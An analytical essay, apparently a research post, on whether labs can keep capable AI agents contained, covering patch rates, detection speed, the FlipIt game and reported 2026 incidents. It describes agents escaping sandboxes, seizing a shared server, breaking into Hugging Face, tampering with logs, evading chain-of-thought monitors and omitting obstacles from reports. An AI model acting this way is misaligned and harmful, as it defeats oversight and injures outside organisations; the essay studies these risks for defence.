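A laboratory that trusts its container may train models it would otherwise consider too dangerous. If the container cuts the risk of each run to a tenth and the laboratory then does ten times as many runs, the total risk is about the same as before. The laboratory would then be developing models faster, but it would be wrong to think it was safer.

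Whether this happens depends on what the laboratory does while the barrier holds. If it only repairs the barrier, it will need it just as much for the next model. It gains more by learning how to make the next model less dependent on the barrier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a modest example from July. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that their existing tests had missed. They suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, worked on the model's alignment and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. Then they restored limited access.

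In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest something similar for the whole industry. Governments would specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster. The researchers are not sure the benefits of such pacing outweigh its downsides.

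OpenAI's November post describes how the company plans to shift its reliance from security towards alignment. During training, when a model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the company depends more on alignment, and the model has to pass a safety review before each new stage. This shift makes sense only if the evidence of alignment improves between stages. Otherwise OpenAI would be relaxing its security controls merely because it wants to use the model.

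### When to stop relying on a barrier

Developers can decide in advance which capabilities would make them stop. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in those it examined. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model with a Critical capability, even if the company never plans to release it.

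Such a threshold is useful only if the developer acts before being certain that the model has crossed it, because waiting for proof could mean waiting until the model escapes. OpenAI acted early with Astra, tightening its monitoring once it judged that the model *may* have reached the Critical level.

Another limit is how much tests of the barrier can show. If nobody gets through in $N$ independent attempts, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about $3/N$. After 3,000 failed attempts, that upper bound would be 0.1 per cent. If the chance were actually that high, 1,200 real attempts would probably include a success, as calculated earlier. To be equally confident that the chance of any success in 1,200 attempts is below 1 per cent, the tester would need about 360,000 failures in a row.

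These figures also assume that the tester is as capable as the contained system, but last year's model may be less capable. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers therefore use checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to attack the container. They should then stop relying on the container once the model is clearly more capable than the latest checkpoint that tried and failed to escape. Even this won't work if the checkpoint recognises the test and holds back.

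A contained system's attempts to do something forbidden are also a warning, even when they fail. Thezvi wants developers to record a misalignment incident as soon as a model intends or attempts such an act, even if a barrier stops it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt shows that the barrier is preventing behaviour that the developers had hoped alignment would prevent. If such attempts become more frequent from one version to the next, the developers should stop scaling up before one succeeds.

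Under OpenAI's proposal, as described in September, the senior leaders who review a run's safety case can veto the run, and they work for the company whose run would stop. Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff. Internal oversight bodies could read and audit the safety cases, but the proposal does not give them a veto.

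## Can flaws be fixed faster than an AI can find them?

How long a barrier delays an intruder depends on how many flaws it has and how quickly its owners repair them. If there are few flaws and they stay fixed, a patient defender eventually repairs them all, leaving the intruder no way in. If there are many flaws, or new ones appear as fast as people fix old ones, anyone who keeps searching will keep finding more.

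Suppose a piece of software contains $V$ flaws, its owners find and repair a fraction $f$ of them each month, and changes to the code add $b$ new ones. A month later the number is

$$V_{\text{next}} = (1-f)V + b.$$

If a system starts with 1,000 flaws and its owners find half of the remaining flaws every month, about one is left after ten months, provided nobody changes the code. If changes add ten flaws a month, the number left eventually settles at $b/f$, where $b$ is the number of new flaws per month and $f$ is the share that the owners find each month. Here that is 20, however long the owners keep searching. Halving the number of new flaws therefore helps as much as doubling the share that the owners find. The formula is optimistic in assuming that $f$ stays constant. The owners find the easy flaws first, so $f$ probably shrinks over time unless the search tools improve.

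### How long flaws lasted before AI

Two older studies give some idea of these quantities from when people did nearly all the searching. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 zero-day exploits (working programs that take advantage of zero-days). On average, a flaw became public 6.9 years after it was privately discovered. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, but another quarter stayed private for more than nine and a half years.

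Ablon and Bogart also estimated that, in a typical year, outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a private stockpile. If defenders found so small a share of the flaws known to a contained AI, repairs would hardly reduce its options. But the figure describes human researchers spread across a vast amount of software, and a laboratory that uses a capable model to search one small container should do much better.

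In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied whether software gets safer with age by following the operating system OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years. About 61 per cent of the code in the last version had not changed since the first, and 62 per cent of the reported flaws were already in the first version. People reported these original flaws less and less often, as one would expect if they were running out. But half of them took at least 2.6 years to find, in a system whose developers were unusually careful about security.

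So the older evidence supports the defender's hope when people leave the code unchanged, but only over a period of years, and a new AI model arrives every few months.

### Project Glasswing's count, from suspicion to repair

In April 2026, Anthropic launched a programme that gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before other AI developers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity after a month. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. These results are more informative because Anthropic gives a number for each stage, from finding flaws to fixing them. In November, Anthropic (2026) published newer totals, which cover all severities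 and include results from other Claude models.

| Stage | May, rated high or critical | November, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. By November, reviewers had confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they had checked, so most are clearly not false alarms. This measure is generous because it counts bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The model also overrated severity. People assessed 1,752 flaws in May and agreed that only 1,094 were high or critical.

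The later rows don't follow directly from the earlier ones because 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without independent review. Even so, candidates accumulated much faster than patches. Counting every severity, the model had produced 23,019 candidates by late May, and the total grew by nearly 15,000 over roughly the next five months. Even if all 629 patches had arrived in those months, there would have been about 24 new candidates for each patch. Some of the growth comes from the wider range of models, and some candidates will turn out to be false or duplicates, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

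Patching is slow mostly because there are too few people to do it. According to Anthropic, a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. In May, the company could also point out that it was early in the 90 days maintainers normally get before disclosure, and that it had probably missed some patches in its count. By November, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported in May, although the headline total doesn't separate old reports from recent ones.

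Repairs go much faster when an organisation fixes its own code. Business customers of Anthropic's security product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, more than three times the open-source total in the table. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that figure, and the flaws may have been easier to fix, but the company sensibly attributes the speed to customers not having to find a volunteer, convince them and wait. AI can also write repairs. iTnews' *Google DeepMind tackles software vulnerabilities with AI agent* reports that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months of 2025, though people reviewed each one before submission.

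In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws anyone had patched, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic's dashboard now publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can check that a disclosed flaw matches what the company recorded earlier, but they still can't check the thousands that remain secret.

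Those secret findings are also a hazard for containment. By November, reviewers had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than the firms had passed on to maintainers. Some are duplicates or will never need a fix, but Anthropic acknowledges a backlog of real, unreported flaws. A laboratory with such a list must keep it away from its own agents, which could otherwise exploit the flaws without having to find them.

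### More flaws found, but how many left?

The number of flaws people disclose rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google data in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) reports that Oracle alone patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, a record for the company. These totals are little help in estimating how many flaws remain, because more searching turns up more flaws whether few or many are left.

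A second search of the same program is better evidence. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Only two releases separate those versions, so new code is unlikely to explain most of the increase. The flaws were probably already there, and the first search missed them because the model was weaker or Mozilla searched less hard.

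This weakens the claim that defenders can now find all the defects. Anyone who treated the earlier search as nearly complete would have been wrong by a factor of ten. It also strengthens the earlier concern about a guard a generation behind the system it watches.

The result for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more encouraging. Mythos found only one vulnerability there, according to SecurityWeek, whose headline described experts as divided about what this meant. Firefox should have more flaws because it contains far more code, but one is still very few. Perhaps years of scrutiny had removed nearly all of curl's flaws. Or perhaps the remaining ones are of a kind that Mythos can't detect, and a better model might find another fifty. The result is therefore reassuring only about searchers no more capable than Mythos.

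AI searches may also overlap more than RAND's human searches did. Anthropic cut its totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another. Such overlap would favour a defender who lets a copy of the contained system search first. But Anthropic doesn't publish the number of duplicates, and some may come from one flaw causing several different crashes.

Defenders have occasionally found a flaw just before attackers could use it. iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation* describes a flaw in SQLite that, according to Google, only attackers knew about until Google's AI agent found it in 2025. In May 2026, Google said that finding another attacker's exploit early may have prevented a large-scale attack. Both accounts come from Google, which made the discoveries, and two successes don't show how often defenders find flaws too late.

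### What happened in contests

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in the software used for the final, in August 2025, and the teams' systems found 54 and patched 43. The systems also found 18 real flaws that were already in the software, and supplied patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. At that price, a laboratory could search every component of its container many times over for less than one engineer's salary.

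But nobody was attacking the software during the final. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest from the same year that did include attackers. Two AI teams played 23 matches, each team with an identical vulnerable machine. One agent on each team defended the team's machine while another tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

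The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 54.3 per cent of cases, while the attacking agents got in 28.3 per cent of the time, a statistically significant difference. The defenders' rate fell to 23.9 per cent when a successful defence also had to keep the machine's services running, and to 15.2 per cent when the attackers also had to fail completely. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' rate.

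That doesn't show that the sides were equal. With 46 teams, figures of 23.9 and 28.3 per cent are compatible with anything from a clear advantage for attackers to a fairly clear one for defenders. The first comparison is also uneven, because a defender who patches one flaw may leave three others open.

Evidence of a successful break-in decided only 3 of the 11 matches with a winner. The rest depended on which team had kept its services running, and defenders often lose points there by breaking something during a repair. A bank can't accept that kind of repair, but a laboratory can, because a container that stops working also stops the agent inside it, so the laboratory loses some computing time without letting the agent escape.

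The defending agents started with full administrative access to their machines, while the attackers had only a network address. A laboratory's defenders have the same kind of access, but an AI agent in a container starts inside the laboratory's systems. Claude Sonnet 4 was also well behind the models of late 2026, and attack and defence skills may not have improved equally since.

### A published fix is also a warning to attackers

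Outside the laboratory, a flaw isn't fully fixed until everyone who runs the software has installed the patch. Until then, the patch helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Security researchers call a flaw in this state an n-day, as opposed to a zero-day.

In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence team reported an AI system that exploited this delay without human involvement. The system read new patches for popular web software, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked sites that had not installed them. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age that this was the first attacker her team had identified that automated the whole sequence (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*). According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the evidence came from a server the operator had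 left exposed, which also held data stolen from victims.

The time available for patching was already short. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* reports that the gap between disclosure and attack fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes two flaws in office printing software in August 2026. Security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day of disclosure, and on the fourth day an attacker was hitting hundreds of organisations. For comparison, Murphy and Stone cite Ablon and Bogart's 2017 finding that turning a flaw into an exploit took about three weeks on average, though for unpublished flaws.

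A business that installs updates after two weeks would have been exposed to the August attack for ten days. Most businesses in the British survey mentioned earlier had no policy of installing updates even that quickly. If attackers are already using a flaw in an internet-facing system, India's cyber-security agency now asks organisations to fix it within 12 hours where feasible. Some owners have no patch to install. Hindustan Times reports that most of the French supermarket refrigeration systems that failed in cyberattacks in October were older models that no longer received patches.

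Defensive searches can make this problem worse. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, according to Help Net Security. The search was still justified, since somebody else might have found the flaw first. But counting discoveries overstates the benefit to defenders unless the count also accounts for the machines that attackers broke into before their owners fixed them.

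So far, AI seems to have helped attackers more with already disclosed flaws than with new ones. Attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 the year before, and Google's researchers suggest that n-days account for most of the overall growth in exploitation. Only about one in 431 disclosed flaws was seen being exploited. This gives ordinary organisations some room to choose which flaws to fix first, but that ratio is a poor guide to the risk from a contained agent, which would concentrate on whatever flaws its own container had.

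The automated attacks generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code, which makes them easier for defenders to spot. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) notes that many exploits written by AI don't work, though researchers still lose time checking them. Google expects the tools to become harder to detect as the models improve.

Poorly defended organisations used to benefit from attackers' limited time. Murphy and Stone argue that there were always far more vulnerable companies than skilled people to attack them. To use invented figures, a break-in that earns $500 on average isn't worth attempting if it takes $2,000 of an expert's time, but it is if the cost falls to $50. Murphy and Stone also quote Lohn's 2025 expectation that AI will leave "a larger number of more complex products to defend", which means a larger $b$ in the formula above. Lohn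 thinks AI could also help people design less vulnerable products, but he points out that security staff are scarce everywhere and that small organisations, some of which run critical infrastructure, are short of money.

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) conclude in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that attackers gain in the short term, mainly because attacking has become cheap and needs less skill, but their argument is conceptual and not based on measurements. Writing for Google in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects software to end up harder to exploit than ever, but only after a dangerous transition. The evidence from 2026 fits the dangerous transition quite well. The more secure software is still a forecast, and it depends on organisations that currently take weeks to install a patch.

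### A container the laboratory can rebuild

A laboratory has a much easier task because it controls its container's software and can install a repair everywhere in an afternoon. It doesn't have to persuade the public to install updates or repair old appliances. Fixing flaws before release can be just as quick. SC Media's *Google’s Big Sleep LLM agent discovers exploitable bug in SQLite* reports that when Google's AI found a flaw in SQLite in 2024, the developers fixed it the day they heard about it.

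The benefit of quick repairs is easy to calculate. On average, the number of known but unrepaired flaws is

$$L = \lambda W,$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which people find flaws and $W$ is the average time a repair takes. If a laboratory finds ten a week and waits two weeks for each repair, it has about 20 open flaws at any moment. If each repair takes a day, it has between one and two. It can reduce even that to zero by pausing the agents whenever a serious flaw is open, if its managers are willing to bear the cost.

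But laboratories don't write most of this software. The flaws that Anthropic lists with public records include a high-severity one in Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, and others in the Linux kernel and in runc, a program for starting isolated containers. Many companies build sandboxes from these parts. A laboratory that waits for volunteers to repair them faces the same delays as everyone else. Because the code is open, the laboratory could instead write its own repair, or switch off the affected feature until one arrives.

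The container around an AI is usually larger than the ideal. A training cluster includes package servers, storage, monitoring and drivers for thousands of processors, and engineers change some of it every week. Several of the 2026 incidents also started with a misconfiguration, which patching does not fix.

Even so, the experience of open-source maintainers and unpatched businesses is weak evidence that a laboratory would repair flaws too slowly. Those failures come from slow repair by people who don't control the code or can't install the fix. The Firefox result should worry a laboratory more, because it suggests that a stronger model finds many flaws that a weaker one missed, and quick repairs don't help with flaws that nobody has found.

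### A test that could settle it

A laboratory could test this directly by freezing one version of its container, except for repairs. Each new model would search it with the same amount of computing power, and engineers would repair every serious flaw before the next model's turn. If four successive models found 200, 30, 4 and 0 new flaws, the flaws would be running out faster than the models' ability to find them was growing. If they found 200, 180, 220 and 190, each model would be finding flaws the last one couldn't, and the laboratory should not expect its repairs to hold against the next. The count should include only flaws that would help an agent cross a barrier, not harmless crashes.

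The frozen version measures only how dense the flaws are. To measure how often changes introduce new ones, the laboratory would run the same search on each week's changes and count the serious flaws per thousand altered lines. If that number stays well above zero after the developers' own AI has checked the changes, the laboratory should change its container less often.

It would also need to know how much the two sides' findings overlap. It could let the newest model search a copy of the container while the defenders search separately, then compare the lists. If the defenders had already found all 60 serious flaws on the model's list, they could be 95 per cent confident of missing fewer than 5 per cent of what such a model finds. To show that they miss fewer than 1 per cent, they would need to match a list of about 300. A well-built container may not have that many serious flaws, so the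 laboratories with the best containers would have the most trouble showing such a low miss rate with this test. The test also assumes that the model reports everything it finds.

No laboratory appears to have published a series like this for its own container. Mozilla's two searches come closest, but they examined a web browser and used two models, and it is unknown how much the effort differed between the searches.

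## Can detection and response keep pace with a system that keeps improving?

A laboratory will miss some flaws in its container, however quickly it repairs the ones it finds. If the system escapes through a missed flaw, the defender has to notice and stop it before it does serious harm. The defender's chances depend on how fast the system works and how well it hides, and both can change with every new version.

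### Measured growth in hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures hacking ability by the length of task a model can handle. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

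These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the test can barely measure how capable those models are. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, so the results understate what the models can do. But leaving out any one model only moves the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

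AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. The first, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. A later checkpoint of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range that no model had solved before. A laboratory that reviewed its barriers only when it released a new model would have missed that improvement.

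AISI noted that these networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. The results therefore measure how well a model attacks when being detected has no consequences.

### Zero Energy, a harder range without a security team

In December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted route to the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

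The newer model was also much faster. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A security team that took a full day to notice and stop an intruder would have been in time for the median GPT-6 Astra run but too late for the median GPT-6.2 Astra run.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' stronger protections.

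The range was itself misconfigured, so the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though still without login credentials, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The mistake remained even though specialists had built the network to be hard to attack and the NCSC had helped review its security.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. Its *path to astra* explains that a model can reach this level by carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is reasonably good evidence that both models can do this in a simulation, but very weak evidence about whether anyone would catch them.

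### Are stronger models also harder to detect?

A model could get better at breaking in without getting better at hiding. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test report from a security company, has some evidence of this. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 85 to 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, and from 94 to 100 per cent on simulated network attacks. On evasion, it rose only from 51 to 52 per cent. If that pattern continued, detection would become more valuable with each generation, because models would get better at overcoming other defences but not at evading detection.

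Chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works for signs of trouble, may become less effective as models improve. Thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Thezvi expects this kind of monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some escape attempts.

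These results concern different models and different kinds of evasion, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that a defender should rely more on records of what a system did than on the system's own account of why. Such records can withstand tampering. When OpenAI investigated its July incident, it found that models had tried to tamper with the logs of their work, but none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw.

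### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If each version helps developers build the next one faster, the defender will have less and less time to adapt. Some evidence suggests that this has begun. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework compared this level to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. AISI's doubling times are also shrinking, as one would expect if AI were speeding up AI research, although more spending or better training methods could explain this too.

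METR's figures for software tasks, however, show a steady doubling time since late 2024, which AISI calculates as 4.2 months, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. If AI were greatly accelerating its own development, the doubling time should be getting shorter. AI could still be having some effect, because its help might only be making up for research getting harder.

The large share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes is a poor guide to speed. Suppose that coding takes up 40 per cent of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes

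$$0.6 + \frac{0.4}{10} = 0.64$$

of the original time, so it is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the project would be less than 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

AI is probably speeding up its own development somewhat, but the public evidence doesn't show a runaway process. A defender would be unwise to plan around a forecast either way. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, notes that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and progress still exceeded them.

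### How often to review a barrier

The doubling time can be turned into a rough schedule. If ability doubles every $d$ months and the defender reviews a barrier every $T$ months, then by the next review the system's ability has grown by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}.$$

The table uses AISI's two estimates and a hypothetical faster one.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months |
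|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 16 times |
| Three months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| One month | 1.09 times | 1.16 times | 1.26 times |

If a system's ability doubles every 4.7 months, the system becomes about 5.9 times as able between yearly reviews of a barrier. To keep that growth below 10 per cent, the defender would need to review the barrier about every 20 days. If each review takes six weeks, the system is about 1.2 times as able at the end of the review as at the start.

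"Ability" here means the length of task a system can complete. The chance of escape does not rise in proportion to that length. A system that can complete tasks 16 per cent longer may be no more likely to escape, or it may now be able to complete the one step that was stopping it. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 per cent with GPT-6 Astra.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a laboratory's models improve in steps, whenever training produces a stronger checkpoint. It would therefore make more sense to review the barriers before each new checkpoint gets access to tools, and to rely on scheduled reviews only as a backstop.

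### The FlipIt game

Reviews depend on somebody recognising a problem. A defender can also act without detecting anything, for example by rebuilding the container from a clean copy in case an intruder has taken it over. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies how often this is worth doing, using a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a computer or a secret key. Either player can take control at any moment but loses points for each move. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving.

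Suppose first that both sides move at regular intervals, with no coordination between their schedules. If the defender rebuilds the container every day and the intruder retakes it every ten days, the intruder arrives at a random point between two rebuilds and keeps control for half a day on average. Half a day in ten is 5 per cent. More generally, if $r_{\text{slow}}$ and $r_{\text{fast}}$ are how often the two sides move, the slower side holds the resource for a share of the time equal to

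$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{r_{\text{slow}}}{r_{\text{fast}}}.$$

A defender who rebuilds the container daily controls it for only 1/48 of the time, or about 2 per cent, if an intruder retakes it every hour.

An intruder who knows the defender's schedule can retake the container immediately after each daily rebuild, and so control it almost all the time with one move a day. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend unpredictable intervals against an intruder who can learn when the defender last moved. If the times between rebuilds follow an exponential distribution, knowing how long ago the last one happened doesn't help the intruder predict the next.

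The table shows the share of the time that the intruder has control when the defender rebuilds once a day on average.

| Defender's schedule | Intruder moves every ten days | Every day | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, and the intruder doesn't know it | 5% | 50% | 98% |
| Regular, and the intruder moves just after a rebuild | 10% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Random | 10% | 63% | 98% |

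Random timing is worse than a secret regular schedule against a slow intruder, but the schedule may not stay secret. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the organisation's research.

Van Dijk and colleagues also found that a defender who moves fast enough can make the attacker give up, because staying in control costs the attacker more than it is worth. This works only if the defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's. They saw huge potential in virtual machines because these are cheap to replace, and Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to refreshing them. But an AI agent may not weigh costs this way. If its developers have trained it to persist and somebody else pays for the computing, it has little reason to give up.

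The defender also has to rebuild more often as the system improves. Suppose the time the intruder needs to retake the container halves every 4.7 months, though AISI has not measured this. An intruder that needs ten days at first would need only one day after about 16 months, which is the interval between daily rebuilds. To keep the intruder's share at 5 per cent for two years, the defender would eventually have to rebuild about every 42 minutes. Rebuilding that often could be automated, but an agent working on a week-long task would lose its work each time unless the laboratory saved it, and a saved file could carry the intrusion into the new container.

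Even 5 per cent is about 18 days a year. That may be acceptable if the intruder only uses spare computing time, but one hour could be enough to copy a password or attack another organisation.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident is the most detailed public record of how long detection and response took. The company was testing models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but they could reach a shared internal server that supplied code libraries. OpenAI gives the following sequence of events.

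| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8–26 | Agents in training start using the shared server to exchange messages, and some reach the internet. An internal team sees some of this activity. |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator control of the server. An alert leads staff to the evaluation, but they advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 4–7 | The agents' activity overloads the server. OpenAI takes it offline, makes repairs and resumes the evaluations. |
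| July 8–10 | Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face to ask, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and begins to contain them. |
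| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the model family behind most of the activity, finding and stopping one last checkpoint on July 29. |

METR investigated independently and counted about 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The traffic had already brought down a server on July 4, but OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not realise at the time that the agents were using a message board, or why it mattered.

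Several kinds of barrier failed. Agents broke out of their sandbox into the virtual machine it ran on, and used zero-days in the shared server to get past the network controls. Many jobs also used the same login credentials for that server, which was a set-up weakness rather than a software flaw. Much of the isolation depended on this one server, and a shared point of failure like this makes layered defences less useful than they look.

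The alert came on July 19, eleven days after the renewed internet access on July 8. It was triggered by other agents' separate activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected it to Hugging Face only after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and comparing findings with the company. Without that separate activity, OpenAI might have taken even longer to make the connection.

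By contrast, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. A team that took a day to respond would have been too late to prevent this. OpenAI's later target of a pause within an hour would have been fast enough if the monitor had noticed the intrusion when it began.

OpenAI ended the activity by stopping the evaluations, deleting accounts the agents had created and cutting the research environment's outside connections. It later removed the shared server from that environment. Hugging Face had already replaced at least two of the stolen credentials. None of these steps needed technology more advanced than the agents, and OpenAI could have taken most of them after the June alert, two weeks before the intrusion. Acting then might not have prevented the intrusion, since other runs could have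 found the same flaws, but it would have given the staff a better chance.

OpenAI also had a suitable detector that it wasn't using. Its coding product has a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI tested this reviewer on records from the incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it was given. This is encouraging, but a test on runs already known to be bad doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in ordinary work.

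In one of the main model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Counting incidents alone would not have revealed this increase, so a monitor also needs to record how serious each incident is.

### The other incidents of 2026

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Up to about three months therefore passed between the earliest breach and the disclosure, though the company may have noticed some of the breaches sooner.

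OpenAI's September incident began with a faulty network filter. Detection was much faster than in July, but the response was still slow. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built the control behind its new stop switch into the system that runs its models, so research teams don't have to supply their own.

In early November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described a different kind of case, in which an internal OpenAI model tried to reach the internet after its approved connection had failed. The model was trying to get around the barrier itself, and no setting had been left open for it. This was at least a warning, which defenders should record even when the barrier holds.

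AISI had its own incident during a routine hacking test, when agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI looked for lessons mainly in the behaviour of the model, Mythos 5, and in how people oversaw it, so the case is not clearly either a misconfiguration or a defeated barrier. In later simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported them in 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

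There may be many more cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation, and the 80 could range from serious intrusions to blocked attempts.

The cause of an incident affects how the defender should respond. Automated checks can find misconfigurations without keeping up with the newest model, but they won't find a zero-day that older models have missed. In the July incident, agents used both zero-days and carelessly shared credentials, so fixing only the settings would not have been enough.

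### Slowing the improvement itself

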